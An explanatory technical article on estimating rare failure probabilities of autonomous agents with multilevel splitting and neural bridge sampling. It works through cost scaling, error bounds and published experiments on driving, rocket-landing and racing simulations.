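In *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, Cérou and Guyader (2014) trace splitting to the 1950s, when Kahn and Harris used it to study particle transmission and Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth used it to study the shapes of polymer molecules.

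### How the population moves towards failure

The first factor is easy to estimate with ordinary runs. The second is harder, because it needs conditions drawn from the operating distribution restricted to those that already reach s₁, and the tester usually has no direct way to draw them. Splitting produces them by copying and moving the runs that got that far:

1. Draw N conditions from the operating distribution, run the agent on each and record the scores.
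2. Rank the runs by score and set a level that a chosen fraction of them, say 10%, reach.
3. Discard the runs below the level.
4. Copy the survivors at random until the population is back to N.
5. Move each copy to new conditions that still reach the level, using Markov chain Monte Carlo.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the failure threshold, then multiply together the fractions that survived.

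Markov chain Monte Carlo is a way of sampling from a distribution by taking many small random steps, each of which depends only on the current position. Splitting usually uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Take a copy with conditions x and propose a small random change to x′, such as slightly heavier rain or a slightly faster car ahead. Run the agent on x′. If the score falls below the current level, the copy stays at x. Otherwise it moves to x′ with probability

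min(1, f(x′)/f(x)),

where f is the probability density of the operating distribution. (This form assumes that a change from x to x′ is as likely a proposal as the reverse.) The rule uses only a ratio of densities, so the tester doesn't need to know the probability of reaching the level, which would cancel. After enough steps, the copy's position hardly depends on where it started, and it behaves like a fresh draw from the restricted distribution. Each step costs about one run of the agent, which is the main expense of the method.

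Au and Beck brought this procedure to structural engineering in 2001 under the name subset simulation. In their version, each survivor starts a chain, and every position along the chain joins the next population. This takes less computation than keeping only the end of each chain, but it makes neighbouring members of the population more alike. Mathematicians call the procedure adaptive multilevel splitting, "adaptive" because the ranking sets the levels as the test proceeds. Cérou and Guyader treat the two as one method. They prove that for a large population, adaptive levels give the same precision as the best levels fixed in advance, provided the score has a continuous and positive density at each level.

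With adaptive levels, the tester sets every level except the last so that 10% of the population survives. The estimate of p then depends on the number of levels needed to reach failure and the fraction of the last population that fails.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Suppose first that the tester only wants to find one path to failure. With K equally difficult levels, each step succeeds with probability p^(1/K), so it takes p^(−1/K) runs on average to get one success. All K steps together take about

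K × p^(−1/K)

runs. For a failure probability of one in a million, this is a million runs with one level, 2,000 with two, 300 with three and 60 with six. The gain eventually stops, since each extra level also costs something. The logarithm of the cost is ln K + ln(1/p)/K, and its derivative, 1/K − ln(1/p)/K², is zero when K = ln(1/p). Each step then succeeds with probability 1/e, or about 37%, and the total is e × ln(1/p). That comes to 38 runs at one in a million and 56 at one in a billion.

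An accurate estimate needs many such paths. Assume for now that each level's population consists of N independent draws from the right restricted distribution. If pₖ is the true probability of passing level k, the measured fraction has relative variance (1 − pₖ)/(Npₖ), just as in plain sampling. When these are small, the relative variance of the product is close to their sum:

Σ (1 − pₖ)/(Npₖ).

Let every level have the same probability q. Then K = ln(1/p)/ln(1/q), and the sum is K(1 − q)/(Nq). To reach a relative error of e, the tester needs a population of N = K(1 − q)/(qe²). There are K populations, so the total number of draws is

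K²(1 − q)/(qe²) = [ln(1/p)]²/e² × (1 − q)/(q[ln(1/q)]²).

The logarithm appears twice because more levels mean more populations to simulate, and each population must also be larger to offset the errors that add up across levels. For a fixed population size, the relative variance grows as ln(1/p), which is why some descriptions of splitting mention a single logarithm. The logarithm is squared only in the total number of runs.

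The choice of q has little effect over a wide range. The constant multiplying the squared logarithm is 1.70 if 10% survive and 2.08 if half survive. Its minimum is 1.54, when about 20% survive.

### Replacing one run at a time

The tester can also advance a population of N runs one run at a time. In the last-particle variant (runs are called "particles" in this literature), the tester replaces only the lowest-scoring run with a new one that scores higher. Each replacement multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, so if it takes J replacements to reach failure, the estimate is (1 − 1/N)ᴶ.

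A change of scale shows how accurate this is. Measure each score s by −ln P(S ≥ s), the negative logarithm of the chance that a run does at least as badly. On this scale a run's score has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and failure lies at ln(1/p). Exponential variables have no memory, so the runs above any level are spread out above it exactly as the original runs were above zero. The lowest of N runs is on average 1/N above the current level, and reaching failure therefore takes about N × ln(1/p) replacements. More precisely, J has a Poisson distribution with that mean. From this it follows that the average of the estimate is exactly p and its relative variance is

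p^(−1/N) − 1 ≈ ln(1/p)/N.

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that the estimate remains unbiased if the tester replaces several runs at a time, but that replacing one is best for both variance and cost when the population is large. The total cost at relative error e is then

([ln(1/p)]² + ln(1/p))/e²

draws, apart from the computing time spent on sorting. At one in a million, a relative error of 10% takes a population of about 1,400 and a total of about 20,500 draws. This is a quarter of the population needed with levels of 0.1. The disadvantage is that some 19,000 replacements have to happen one after another, whereas a tester who discards 90% of the population can run all the replacements for a level in parallel.

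These results assume that the tester can draw exactly from the restricted distributions, which Bréhier and colleagues call "a severe limitation, from a practical viewpoint". They regard the idealised case as the best the method could do. The assumption matters less for bias than for variance, because *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) extends the unbiasedness result to a much wider class of procedures.

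### A budget in runs

A realistic budget has to include the steps of the Markov chains. Suppose that the tester wants a relative error of 10%, keeps 10% of the population at each level, and moves every copy by ten steps, and that ten steps are enough to make the copies independent. With K levels, the relative variance is 9K/N, so the population must be 900K. The first population costs one run per member and each later one costs ten, for a total of

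900K × (1 + 10(K − 1))

runs.

| Failure probability | Levels | Population | Runs with splitting | Runs with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2 | 1,800 | 19,800 | 9,900 |
| 10⁻³ | 3 | 2,700 | 57,000 | 99,900 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4 | 3,600 | 112,000 | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 5,400 | 275,000 | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9 | 8,100 | 656,000 | 100 billion |

When the failure probability is one in a hundred, splitting needs twice as many runs as plain sampling. The two need the same number at about one in 450, and at one in a million splitting needs about 360 times fewer. Going from one in a million to one in a billion multiplies the number of runs splitting needs by only 2.4.

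The failure probability below which splitting beats plain sampling depends heavily on the length of the chains. If exact draws from the restricted distributions took no more computation than ordinary runs, the last-particle variant would beat plain sampling for any failure rarer than about one in six. With 1,000 chain steps per move instead of ten, splitting with levels of 0.1 beats plain sampling only for failures rarer than about one in 230,000.

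In *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function*, Bernard, Cohen and colleagues (2022) reject splitting for problems in which each run takes a great deal of computation. They estimate that splitting takes about t × N × ln N × ln(1/p) runs, where t is the number of chain steps and N is the population size, compared with N runs for plain sampling. (Bréhier and colleagues attribute the factor of ln N to sorting, which takes no runs.) This comparison gives both methods the same N rather than requiring the same accuracy, so it overstates the case for plain sampling. But splitting does need a minimum number of runs, because a population of a few dozen leaves only a handful of survivors at each level.

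That minimum is still fairly low for a tester who only wants the right order of magnitude. At p = 10⁻⁶, with the same levels and chains as in the table, a population of about 170 gives an estimate within a factor of three of the truth about 95% of the time. This takes roughly 8,800 runs, compared with about five million for plain sampling.

Bernard and colleagues offer an alternative that requires a known limit on how quickly the score can change as the conditions change. It gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds on p, but the gap between them shrinks only as n^(−1/(d−1)), where n is the number of runs and d the number of conditions. With eleven conditions, making the gap ten times smaller would take ten billion times as many runs.

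### When the copies don't move far enough

The squared logarithm depends on the chains making the copies nearly independent. Suppose instead that the tester fixes the levels in advance and the chains never move, so the copies of each survivor are identical. On average, the product of the surviving fractions then equals the fraction of the original N runs that had already failed, so splitting gives no more information than N plain runs. Real chains fall between this extreme and independent draws. With fixed levels, slow chains leave the estimate unbiased but increase its variance, because the population contains fewer distinct runs than its size suggests.

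In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) tested how well splitting works with real chains. They estimated the probability that a random input makes a neural network violate a required property. Each run is one evaluation of the network, and the score measures how close the output is to a violation, for example by the gap between the network's outputs for the correct label and its closest rival.

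The first network Webb and colleagues tested has six inputs and classifies pairs of car trajectories as colliding or not. It is small enough for formal verification, which proves whether any input can violate a property. Verification showed that 172 of 500 properties could fail. For splitting, Webb and colleagues used a population of 10,000, kept 10% at each level and moved every copy by 1,000 steps. Splitting found violations of all 172 properties and estimated a failure probability of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs missed violations of eight of the properties that fail most rarely. An estimate by plain sampling took about three minutes, while a typical splitting estimate took about three seconds.

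They then varied the settings and compared the results with plain sampling for properties with violation probabilities above about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Keeping more survivors at each level reduces the variance in theory, but it biased the estimates for the rarer violations. Longer chains reduced this bias. Keeping 10% worked well, and the chain length then made little difference. Changing the population from 1,000 to 100,000 had no visible effect. Their version of splitting sets both the levels and the size of the chain steps from the evolving population, so the guarantee for fixed levels doesn't cover it.

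This kind of bias is hard for a tester to notice. Webb and colleagues repeated their estimates 30 times and the error bars were barely visible, but these error bars measure only how much the estimates vary between repeats. If the chains are too short in every repeat, the estimates can all be close to the same wrong value. A better check is to lengthen the chains and see whether the estimate changes.

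For images of handwritten digits, chains of 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy and chains of 1,000 gave high accuracy. Colour images with about four times as many inputs needed longer chains for the same accuracy, and chain length mattered most for the rarest violations. So the number of steps per level isn't always constant, and if it has to grow in proportion to the number of levels, the total computation grows with the cube of ln(1/p). That is still polylogarithmic, but if the space of conditions has isolated regions, slow mixing can require much more computation.

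The method also worked on a network with about two million parameters. Webb and colleagues used a population of 300, and each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for plain sampling with five million inputs. The two methods' estimates agreed wherever violations were common enough for plain sampling to find.

Splitting needs an extra rule for agents that may never fail. If the true probability is zero, the levels keep rising without reaching the threshold and the procedure never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and report zero when the running product, which can only fall, drops below a chosen minimum. In one experiment they set this minimum at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. No plain test could check estimates near that small, so confidence in them depends entirely on the chains continuing to work through more than a hundred levels.

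### Failures that the population loses

Agents often fail in several unrelated ways. Suppose half of an agent's failures come from a combination of conditions that occurs once in 10,000 runs, and that a series of small changes to any other run can't produce it without passing below the first level. The Markov chains then can't reach this combination, so the population can include it only if one of the original draws had it. With p = 10⁻⁶ and the population of 5,400 from the table, there is a 58% chance that none did. In most tests, the estimate will therefore be about half the true value, and the surviving fractions will look normal.

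The tester needs about 30,000 original draws to have a 95% chance of including the region, by the same rule of three that applies to plain sampling. In general, the first population must be large compared with one over the probability of the smallest isolated region that matters. If that region is as rare as the failure, splitting saves nothing. Repeating the whole test from fresh populations will reveal a region that only some repeats find. But ten repeats with 5,400 draws each will probably all miss a region with a probability of one in a million.

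The tester can also lose a region after finding it. Step 4 copies survivors at random, so if only two or three members represent a type of failure at some level, all of them may disappear by chance. A larger population makes this less likely.

### Scores that give the wrong warning

In the procedure described so far, the tester chooses all the conditions before a run begins. Some testers instead save the simulator's state when a run reaches a level, make several copies, and let each continue with fresh random events. This version needs no Markov chains, because the fresh events make the copies diverge. But the score must now rank unfinished runs by how likely they are to end in failure.

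Suppose a car can come within one second of a collision in two ways. In one run in 100, it brakes late behind a slower car, and one in a million of these runs ends in a crash. In one run in 100,000, low sun blinds its camera, and one in ten of these runs ends in a crash. Almost all crashes come from the blinded camera, yet blinded-camera runs are only about 0.1% of those that reach the one-second level. A population of 5,400 runs at that level contains about five with a blinded camera, so the relative error of the estimate is at least 43%. Reducing the error to 10% takes at least 100 blinded-camera runs, which requires a population of about 100,000.

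Glasserman and co-authors analysed the efficiency of splitting in *A Large Deviations Perspective on the Efficiency of Multilevel Splitting*. In the car example, the dangerous runs make up a fraction of the population equal to about √p. If this still holds as failures become rarer, the population has to grow at least as fast as 1/√p, and the computation required is no longer polylogarithmic. This can happen even when the levels are evenly spaced and each is easy to reach, because most runs reach them in a different way from the runs that typically go on to fail.

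A score that is the same for every successful run is worse still, because the first useful level is then failure itself and splitting becomes plain sampling. A partly flat score has a similar effect. Suppose the score separates the most dangerous 1% of runs from the rest but doesn't rank runs within that 1%. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the last step then has a probability of 10⁻⁴, and measuring it to within 10% takes a population of about a million. Bréhier and colleagues exclude this case from their proofs by requiring the score to vary continuously below the threshold. Without a useful score or some other knowledge of the agent, no method can improve much on plain sampling.

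Some systems fail suddenly. Blanchet and Shi (2013), in *Efficient Splitting-Based Rare Event Simulation Algorithms for Heavy-Tailed Sums*, study sums of heavy-tailed random quantities, where a very large total usually comes from one enormous value rather than many moderately large ones. Just before that value occurs, the running total looks normal, so the tester cannot use it to choose which paths to copy.

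Blanchet and Shi avoid this by splitting on each random quantity separately. They measure each quantity by −ln of the probability of exceeding its value, the same scale used to explain the last-particle variant, and set levels on that scale. They prove that the relative variance of one output then stays bounded, while the work per output grows as the nth power of ln(1/p), where n is the number of quantities in the sum. For the sums of four quantities that they tested, a drop in p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ multiplies the work by about 5. For a sum of twenty, the same formula gives a factor of about 3,300, more than the factor of 1,000 for plain sampling. Blanchet and Shi say that their estimates deteriorate significantly as n grows.

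### Driving simulations

Testing a driving system this way also requires reproducible runs. Metropolis–Hastings compares the scores of x and x′, which makes sense only if the same conditions always give the same score. If the agent or the simulator uses random numbers, the tester has to control the seeds and treat them as part of the conditions. Otherwise, the method may keep a run because it was unlucky, and repeating it will give a different score.

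Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, had to solve this problem before testing OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system. OpenPilot's components normally run in parallel and exchange messages in an unpredictable order, so the researchers made the control components run in a fixed sequence on the CARLA simulator's clock. Each run placed OpenPilot among five other vehicles on a highway for up to ten seconds, with weather, starting positions and the other drivers' behaviour drawn from a distribution. The severity score was the shortest time to collision during the run, and a time below 0.1 seconds counted as a failure.

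They repeated splitting seven times with an initial population of 450 and gave plain sampling the same number of simulations. Plain sampling was more accurate for events more common than about one in 1,000, and splitting was more accurate for rarer ones. OpenPilot failed about once in 10,000 simulations, or once in 1,250 miles, and at that level splitting reduced the variance by a factor of about ten. The budget in the table predicts a factor of nine at the same probability. The agreement is partly luck, because a variance from only seven repeats could easily be wrong by more than half. The reference value was also uncertain, because it came from about 160,000 plain simulations, which would contain about 16 failures and so have a relative error of 25%.

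Norden and colleagues also report using a hundred times fewer simulations than plain sampling, but they combined splitting with importance sampling to achieve this. They trained a normalizing flow on the failures that splitting had found, then used it to draw the importance samples. A normalizing flow is a neural network that transforms simple random numbers into realistic samples with a known density. The comparison is fair in that it includes the simulations used for splitting.

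The failures fell into four groups, combining either direct sunlight or rain with either small or large differences in speed between vehicles. In one crash, sunlight blinded the camera and the vision system correctly gave a very uncertain estimate of where the car ahead was. The planning software didn't respond cautiously to this uncertainty, and the car accelerated into the vehicle in front. The simulator had no radar, which many cars with OpenPilot use, so the estimated failure rate may be too high for those cars. Norden and colleagues warn that the number of samples and how the chains move limit which kinds of failure splitting can find.

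Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, used the version of splitting that copies simulator states. In their simulation, two cars on opposite sides of an empty lane both try to move into it. Six nested ellipses around each car define the levels, and a collision occurs when the innermost ellipses touch. For each setting, they ran the procedure 100 times with a population of 100, which takes at most 60,000 partial runs across the six levels. The estimated collision probability fell from 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ as one car's detection range increased.

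Plain sampling gave estimates similar to those from splitting for the two most dangerous settings and zero for the other three. The agreement supports splitting in those two settings, but the zero for the third setting is puzzling. The two positive plain estimates are 180 and 79 in a million, which suggests that each came from about a million runs. Splitting put the collision probability for the third setting at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, so a million plain runs should have produced seven or eight collisions. The chance of seeing none would be about one in 2,000. Either Zaker and colleagues used fewer plain runs for that setting or the splitting estimate is too high.

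Copying a state requires a simulator that can save a run's complete state and resume from it. A test on a real road can't do this, and neither can a simulation that depends on outside services whose state the tester doesn't control. Metropolis–Hastings starts every run from the beginning, so it doesn't require saving a run partway through, but the tester must still be able to set all the conditions exactly.

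*Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, a 2025 workshop paper by Lipkis and Agogino, uses the same ingredients without sharp levels. Its method first uses reinforcement learning to find a likely sequence of events that leads to failure. Markov chains start from this sequence and sample from a continuous range of distributions, from the operating distribution to the distribution of failures. The penalty for distance from failure grows along this range. Adding up the change along the range gives an estimate of ln p.

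Lipkis and Agogino's method requires a rough measure of distance to failure and a simulation in which the tester controls all the randomness. They tested it on two simple problems and found a small positive bias that shrank as they took more samples. Every chain starts from the same failure, so the estimate depends on whether the chains can reach other types of failure from there. Neural bridge sampling also replaces sharp levels with a gradual sequence of distributions, but it starts with a population drawn from the operating distribution.

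## Neural bridge sampling and its squared-logarithm guarantee

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) adds gradients and a neural network to splitting. It proves an error bound, which implies that the required computation grows as the squared logarithm of the failure probability, and tests the method on six simulated problems, including a rocket landing and a car race.

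### A soft barrier in place of levels

Ordinary splitting discards every run below the current level, however narrowly it missed. Neural bridge sampling instead gives each run a weight that falls smoothly with its distance from failure. Let d(x) be the amount by which the severity score falls short of the failure threshold, with d(x) = 0 for every failure. If f is the density of the operating distribution, stage k samples conditions with a density proportional to

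f(x) × exp(−βₖ d(x)).

The second factor is the exponential barrier, with strength βₖ. The first stage has β₀ = 0, which gives the operating distribution. At a strength of 2, the barrier reduces the density to 37% of its original value for conditions that fall short of failure by 0.5, and to less than 2% for those that fall short by 2, but leaves it unchanged for failures. As the strength grows, the distribution approaches the operating distribution restricted to failures.

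These densities no longer add up to 1. Their total is the normalising constant Zₖ, which equals the average of exp(−βₖ d(X)) over the operating distribution. Z₀ is therefore 1, and because failures keep their full density, they make up a fraction p/Z_K of the final distribution. This gives

p = Z₁/Z₀ × Z₂/Z₁ × … × Z_K/Z_(K−1) × (fraction of failures at stage K).

The procedure for estimating these factors resembles splitting:

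1. Draw N conditions from the operating distribution, run the agent on each and record d.
2. Choose the next barrier strength.
3. Resample the population, favouring runs closer to failure.
4. Move each copy by T steps of a Markov chain.
5. Train a normalizing flow on the new population.
6. Estimate the ratio of normalising constants from the old and new populations.
7. Repeat from step 2 until a chosen fraction s of the population fails, then multiply the factors.

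The method chooses each strength as it runs. Raising the strength from βₖ to β multiplies the density at x by w = exp(−(β − βₖ) d(x)), which lies between 0 and 1. The method picks the largest β for which the average of w over the current population is at least α, then resamples in proportion to w. Sinha and colleagues used α = 0.3, so each full stage makes failures about 3.3 times as common. The last stage is smaller so that the fraction of failures doesn't exceed s.

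### Moving towards failure with gradients

Splitting usually moves its copies by small random changes, many of which lead away from failure. Neural bridge sampling uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the conditions x as the position of a particle and gives it a random velocity. The particle moves through a landscape that is low where the density is high. The gradient of d pushes it towards failure with a force proportional to β, and the operating distribution pulls it back towards likely conditions. After each step, the Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts or rejects the new position, which corrects for errors in the simulated motion. Each step takes one run, which must return the gradient as well as the score.

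Hamiltonian motion preserves volume in the combined space of positions and velocities, so it needs no correction for changes in density. Using the gradient to push every sample straight towards failure would be simpler, but it would squeeze samples together. Correcting their densities would then take second derivatives of the score, which usually require too much computation.

One reviewer objected to the barrier because it has a kink where failure begins, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo normally relies on a smooth function and reversible motion. In NeurIPS's reviews of *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), the reviewer wrote, "Please don't deploy this algorithm on any safety critical procedures". In its meta-review (2020), NeurIPS told the researchers to address the objection and show, empirically or analytically, that the sampler is valid. They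 reply in their published appendix that the kink affects a set of conditions with zero probability and that the Metropolis–Hastings rule still leads to the right distribution.

The reply seems correct. Each gradient step changes the velocity by an amount that depends only on the position, so subtracting the same amount undoes it, even if the gradient jumps. The kink may cause more rejections, but it shouldn't bias the long-run result. The reviewer also reasonably asked for a test against a known answer, which the synthetic problem below provides.

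### Bridges and flows

The average of w over the old population already gives a crude estimate of the next ratio of normalising constants. It depends heavily on the few old runs that came closest to failure. Bridge sampling also uses the new population, by comparing both with an intermediate density, in this case the square root of the product of the two. The estimate is

(average of √w over the old population) ÷ (average of 1/√w over the new population).

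Its accuracy depends on how much the two distributions overlap. The Bhattacharyya coefficient G measures this overlap by integrating the square root of the product of the two normalised densities. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. For large N, one bridge estimate has a relative variance of

(2/N) × (1/G² − 1).

At each stage, the method trains a normalising flow to map the population onto a standard normal distribution, which increases the overlap between neighbouring populations. If two neighbours both look like a standard normal after their own mappings, they overlap almost completely, even if they were far apart before. An invertible mapping leaves the normalising constants unchanged, so the method can compare the mapped populations instead. The mapping also makes awkwardly shaped regions easier for the Markov chains to explore. Training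 the flow takes no runs, but the bridge estimate takes two extra runs per sample at each stage, because the mappings produce new conditions whose scores the tester doesn't yet know.

### Proposition 1 and the squared logarithm

Proposition 1 in the paper concerns large N and T, with s at least 1/3 and p below s. The number of stages K approaches either the whole part of

ln p / ln α

or one more than that. With α = 0.3 and s close to 1, this comes to 12 stages when p is one in a million and 18 when it is one in a billion.

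The proposition also gives the relative mean-square error. One term adds up the errors of the K bridge estimates, another accounts for neighbouring estimates sharing a population, and the last is the error in measuring the final fraction of failures. If 1/G² is at most D at every stage, these terms are at most 2K(D − 1)/N, 2(K − 1)/N and 2/N. They add up to

relative mean-square error ≤ 2KD/N.

Suppose each sample takes c runs per stage, which is T without the flow and T + 2 with it. The total is N(1 + cK) runs, and multiplying this by the error bound cancels N:

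error × runs ≤ 2KD(1 + cK).

For large K, this product is close to 2cDK². Since K is about ln(1/p)/ln(1/α), it grows with the square of ln(1/p) as long as c and D stay fixed. For plain sampling, the same product is (1 − p)/p, so the gain over plain sampling is of order 1/(p [ln(1/p)]²). Sinha and colleagues call the first factor in the product "relative error", but their formula for plain sampling shows they mean relative mean-square error.

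With c = 10 and D = 1/0.3, the bound guarantees a 10% relative error with about 970,000 runs for a failure probability of one in a million, and about 2.2 million runs for one in a billion. It guarantees that the method beats plain sampling only for failures rarer than about one in 3,300.

### Which assumptions matter

Without the flow, the limit D on the overlap holds automatically. Since w is between 0 and 1, √w is at least as large as w. G is the average of √w divided by the square root of the average of w, so G² is at least the average of w, which the method keeps at or above α. Therefore D can be 1/α, or 3.3 in the experiments, however small p becomes.

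With the flow, this argument no longer applies, because a badly trained flow could push neighbouring distributions apart. The extension of the proof to flows assumes that training finds the best possible flow, which Sinha and colleagues admit can be difficult with deep networks. A perfect flow would bring G to 1, leaving only the error from the final fraction of failures. The required number of runs would then grow with ln(1/p) rather than with its square.

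The assumption that the chains mix well is harder to satisfy. Proposition 1 treats the N members of each population as independent draws from the right distribution. As with splitting, the squared-logarithm guarantee no longer holds if harder stages need longer chains. Sinha and colleagues chose T = 8 after trying 4, 8, 12 and 16 on their synthetic problem, and kept that value for the other five problems.

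The method also needs the density of the operating distribution, which the paper assumes is known, and a severity score with a useful gradient. Counting a score and its gradient as one run is fair if the simulator computes both together. But if a tester has to estimate gradients by changing one condition at a time, a problem with a hundred conditions would need about a hundred extra runs per step. The tester could instead use a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the score and its gradient from earlier runs. The Metropolis–Hastings rule can still use the real score, so a poor surrogate need not bias the answer, though it can slow the chains.

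### Six simulated problems

Sinha and colleagues compared the full method with plain sampling, splitting and a version without the flow. They repeated each test ten times and gave all four methods the same number of runs. This number is 50,000 to 100,000 in the main text, but 71,000 to 111,000 for the individual problems in the appendix. With N = 1,000, these figures correspond to 7 to 11 stages, which agrees with the proposition.

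The synthetic problem has two conditions, both standard normal. Failure means the second is at least 3 and the first is either at least 3 or at most −3. The exact failure probability is 2 × 0.00135², or 3.6 × 10⁻⁶.

In MountainCar, a standard exercise for learning agents, a car has to reach a goal on a hilly road. Other researchers had formally verified a small neural network agent, proving that it would score above 90 from any starting position in a certain range if the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting velocity, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The guarantee no longer held under this change, and the agent scored 90 or less about once in 60,000 runs.

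The two rocket designs had to land within 15 metres of the centre of a pad, in wind described by 100 random conditions. Rocket1's boosters could supply up to 15% of the main engine's thrust to correct its course, and Rocket2's up to 10%. The target was a failure rate below one in 100,000 landings. Neither design met it, but for Rocket1 the full method established this with confidence, while plain sampling did not.

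The last two problems used image-based racing agents on random tracks described by 24 conditions. AttentionAgentRacer and WorldModelRacer had nearly identical average scores, 903 and 899. A score of 150 or less counted as a failure. The simulator's graphics software made gradients hard to obtain, so the researchers used a surrogate and retrained it after every 8,000 runs.

The table gives the relative mean-square error of each method. The predicted column applies the formula (1 − p)/(pN) to plain sampling, where N here is the total number of runs.

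| Problem | p | Plain, predicted | Plain, measured | Splitting | Without the flow | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 | 1.182 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.62 | 0.241 | 0.542 | 0.386 | 0.095 |
| Rocket1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 1.104 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Rocket2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.059 | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.44 | 1.087 | 1.021 | 0.903 | 0.229 |
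| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 | 0.951 | 0.818 | 0.784 | 0.122 |

The full method has the smallest error in every row. On the synthetic problem, where the true answer can be calculated, its relative error is about 7%. Relative to the predicted error of plain sampling, which is not affected by chance variation across ten trials, the gain is about 490 times on that problem and 47 on Rocket1. It is between 6 and 9 on MountainCar, Rocket2 and WorldModelRacer, and only about 2 on AttentionAgentRacer.

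The racing figures measure only the variance of the estimates. Simulating a race could take up to a minute, so the reference values came from only two million plain runs, which would contain about 50 failures for one agent and 19 for the other. That gives the reference values relative errors of about 14% and 23%, too large to measure bias properly. If all ten trials had missed the same kind of failure, the table wouldn't show it.

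### Why splitting lost on MountainCar

On MountainCar, splitting had more than twice the error of plain sampling, 0.542 compared with 0.241. Part of the difference is luck, because plain sampling's expected error was about 0.62, and 0.241 is well within the normal scatter of ten trials. Splitting was probably almost no more accurate than plain sampling.

That is still a very poor result for splitting, which used 910 samples and replaced the lowest 10% at each of about 105 levels. If its chains had produced independent samples, its relative variance would have been about 0.013, roughly a fortieth of the measured error. The same calculation gives 0.014 for the synthetic problem, where splitting achieved 0.016. Sinha and colleagues attribute the poor result to the shape of MountainCar's failure region, which is so thin and sharply curved that most moves from inside it land outside. The number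 of conditions is a poor guide to difficulty, since splitting performed much better on the rockets, which have a hundred conditions, than on MountainCar, which has only two.

A NeurIPS reviewer asked how tight the error bound was in practice. Without the flow, D is at most 3.3, and the bound 2KD/N is between 0.047 and 0.073 for the six problems. This version's error stays within the bound on the synthetic problem and both rocket problems, but it is about six times the bound on MountainCar and 12 and 15 times the bound on the two racing problems. The overlap condition holds by design, so the most likely explanation for the larger errors is that eight to ten steps were too few for the chains to mix.

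This also affects the error bars. Sinha and colleagues point out that a tester can estimate every term of the error formula from a single pass of the method, but those estimates also assume good mixing. On MountainCar without the flow, the error calculated this way could never exceed about 0.07, while the actual error was 0.386. A tester who relied on it would report a relative error of at most 26% when the true figure was 62%.

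The flow reduced the error by a factor of four to ten on every problem except Rocket1, where it made little difference. Gradients alone gave a smaller error than splitting on four problems and a larger one on the other two. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the trained network, the part for which the guarantee is weakest.

### How well the tests support the scaling law

Comparing the six problems can't confirm the squared-logarithm scaling. Between Rocket2 and the synthetic problem, p falls by a factor of 67 and the number of stages rises from 7 to 11, so the error bound rises by about 57%. But the full method's measured errors differ by a factor of 45, and the smallest error is for the rarest failure. Over this range, the shape of the failure region matters far more than p.

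Changing the failure threshold within one problem gives a better test. On the synthetic problem, plain sampling was more accurate for probabilities above about 10⁻³, and the other three methods were more accurate below that. On a logarithmic plot, the advantage of neural bridge sampling then grew along a roughly straight line as p shrank. Sinha and colleagues say this agrees with their theory. It does, but the line mostly reflects the growing error of plain sampling. Between 10⁻³ and 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, 1/p grows by a factor of about 280 and the squared logarithm by a factor of 3.3. Over the same range, (1/p)^0.2, which isn't polylogarithmic, grows by a factor of 3.1, and ten trials can't distinguish between the two growth rates.

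A test on much rarer failures would be stronger, and the synthetic problem would allow one with little computation. Raising its threshold from 3 to 5 lowers the exact probability to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³. Between those thresholds, the squared logarithm grows by a factor of 5.5 and the power law by a factor of 29. Even a clear result would apply only to a problem on which the chains already mix well.

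### Later work

An independent replication of the six experiments is hard to find. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, come closest, because they reuse the synthetic problem. They train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples step by step, to generate failures without using gradients. Their aim is to find varied and likely failures rather than to estimate p, and they compare their method with two other search methods, not with neural bridge sampling. (They list the problem's failure probability as 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the exact value, which looks like a slip in the exponent.)

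One obstacle to such comparisons is the number of runs needed to obtain reference values. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports about 800 million plain runs of a simulated road junction over three weeks, which produced some 5,000 failures across four scenarios. One problem in the earlier diffusion work took two billion runs.

Much of the later research tries to do without gradients. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) say in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that Markov chain methods, including neural bridge sampling, generally work only with few conditions, and may need expert knowledge or a differentiable system to handle more. The rocket results fit the point about differentiability, since gradients were available there. *A Bayesian approach to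 breaking things* (2023) found that, where a simulator provides gradients, Markov chains using them converged more than twice as fast as chains without them. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample failures, and is likewise limited to systems that software can differentiate automatically.

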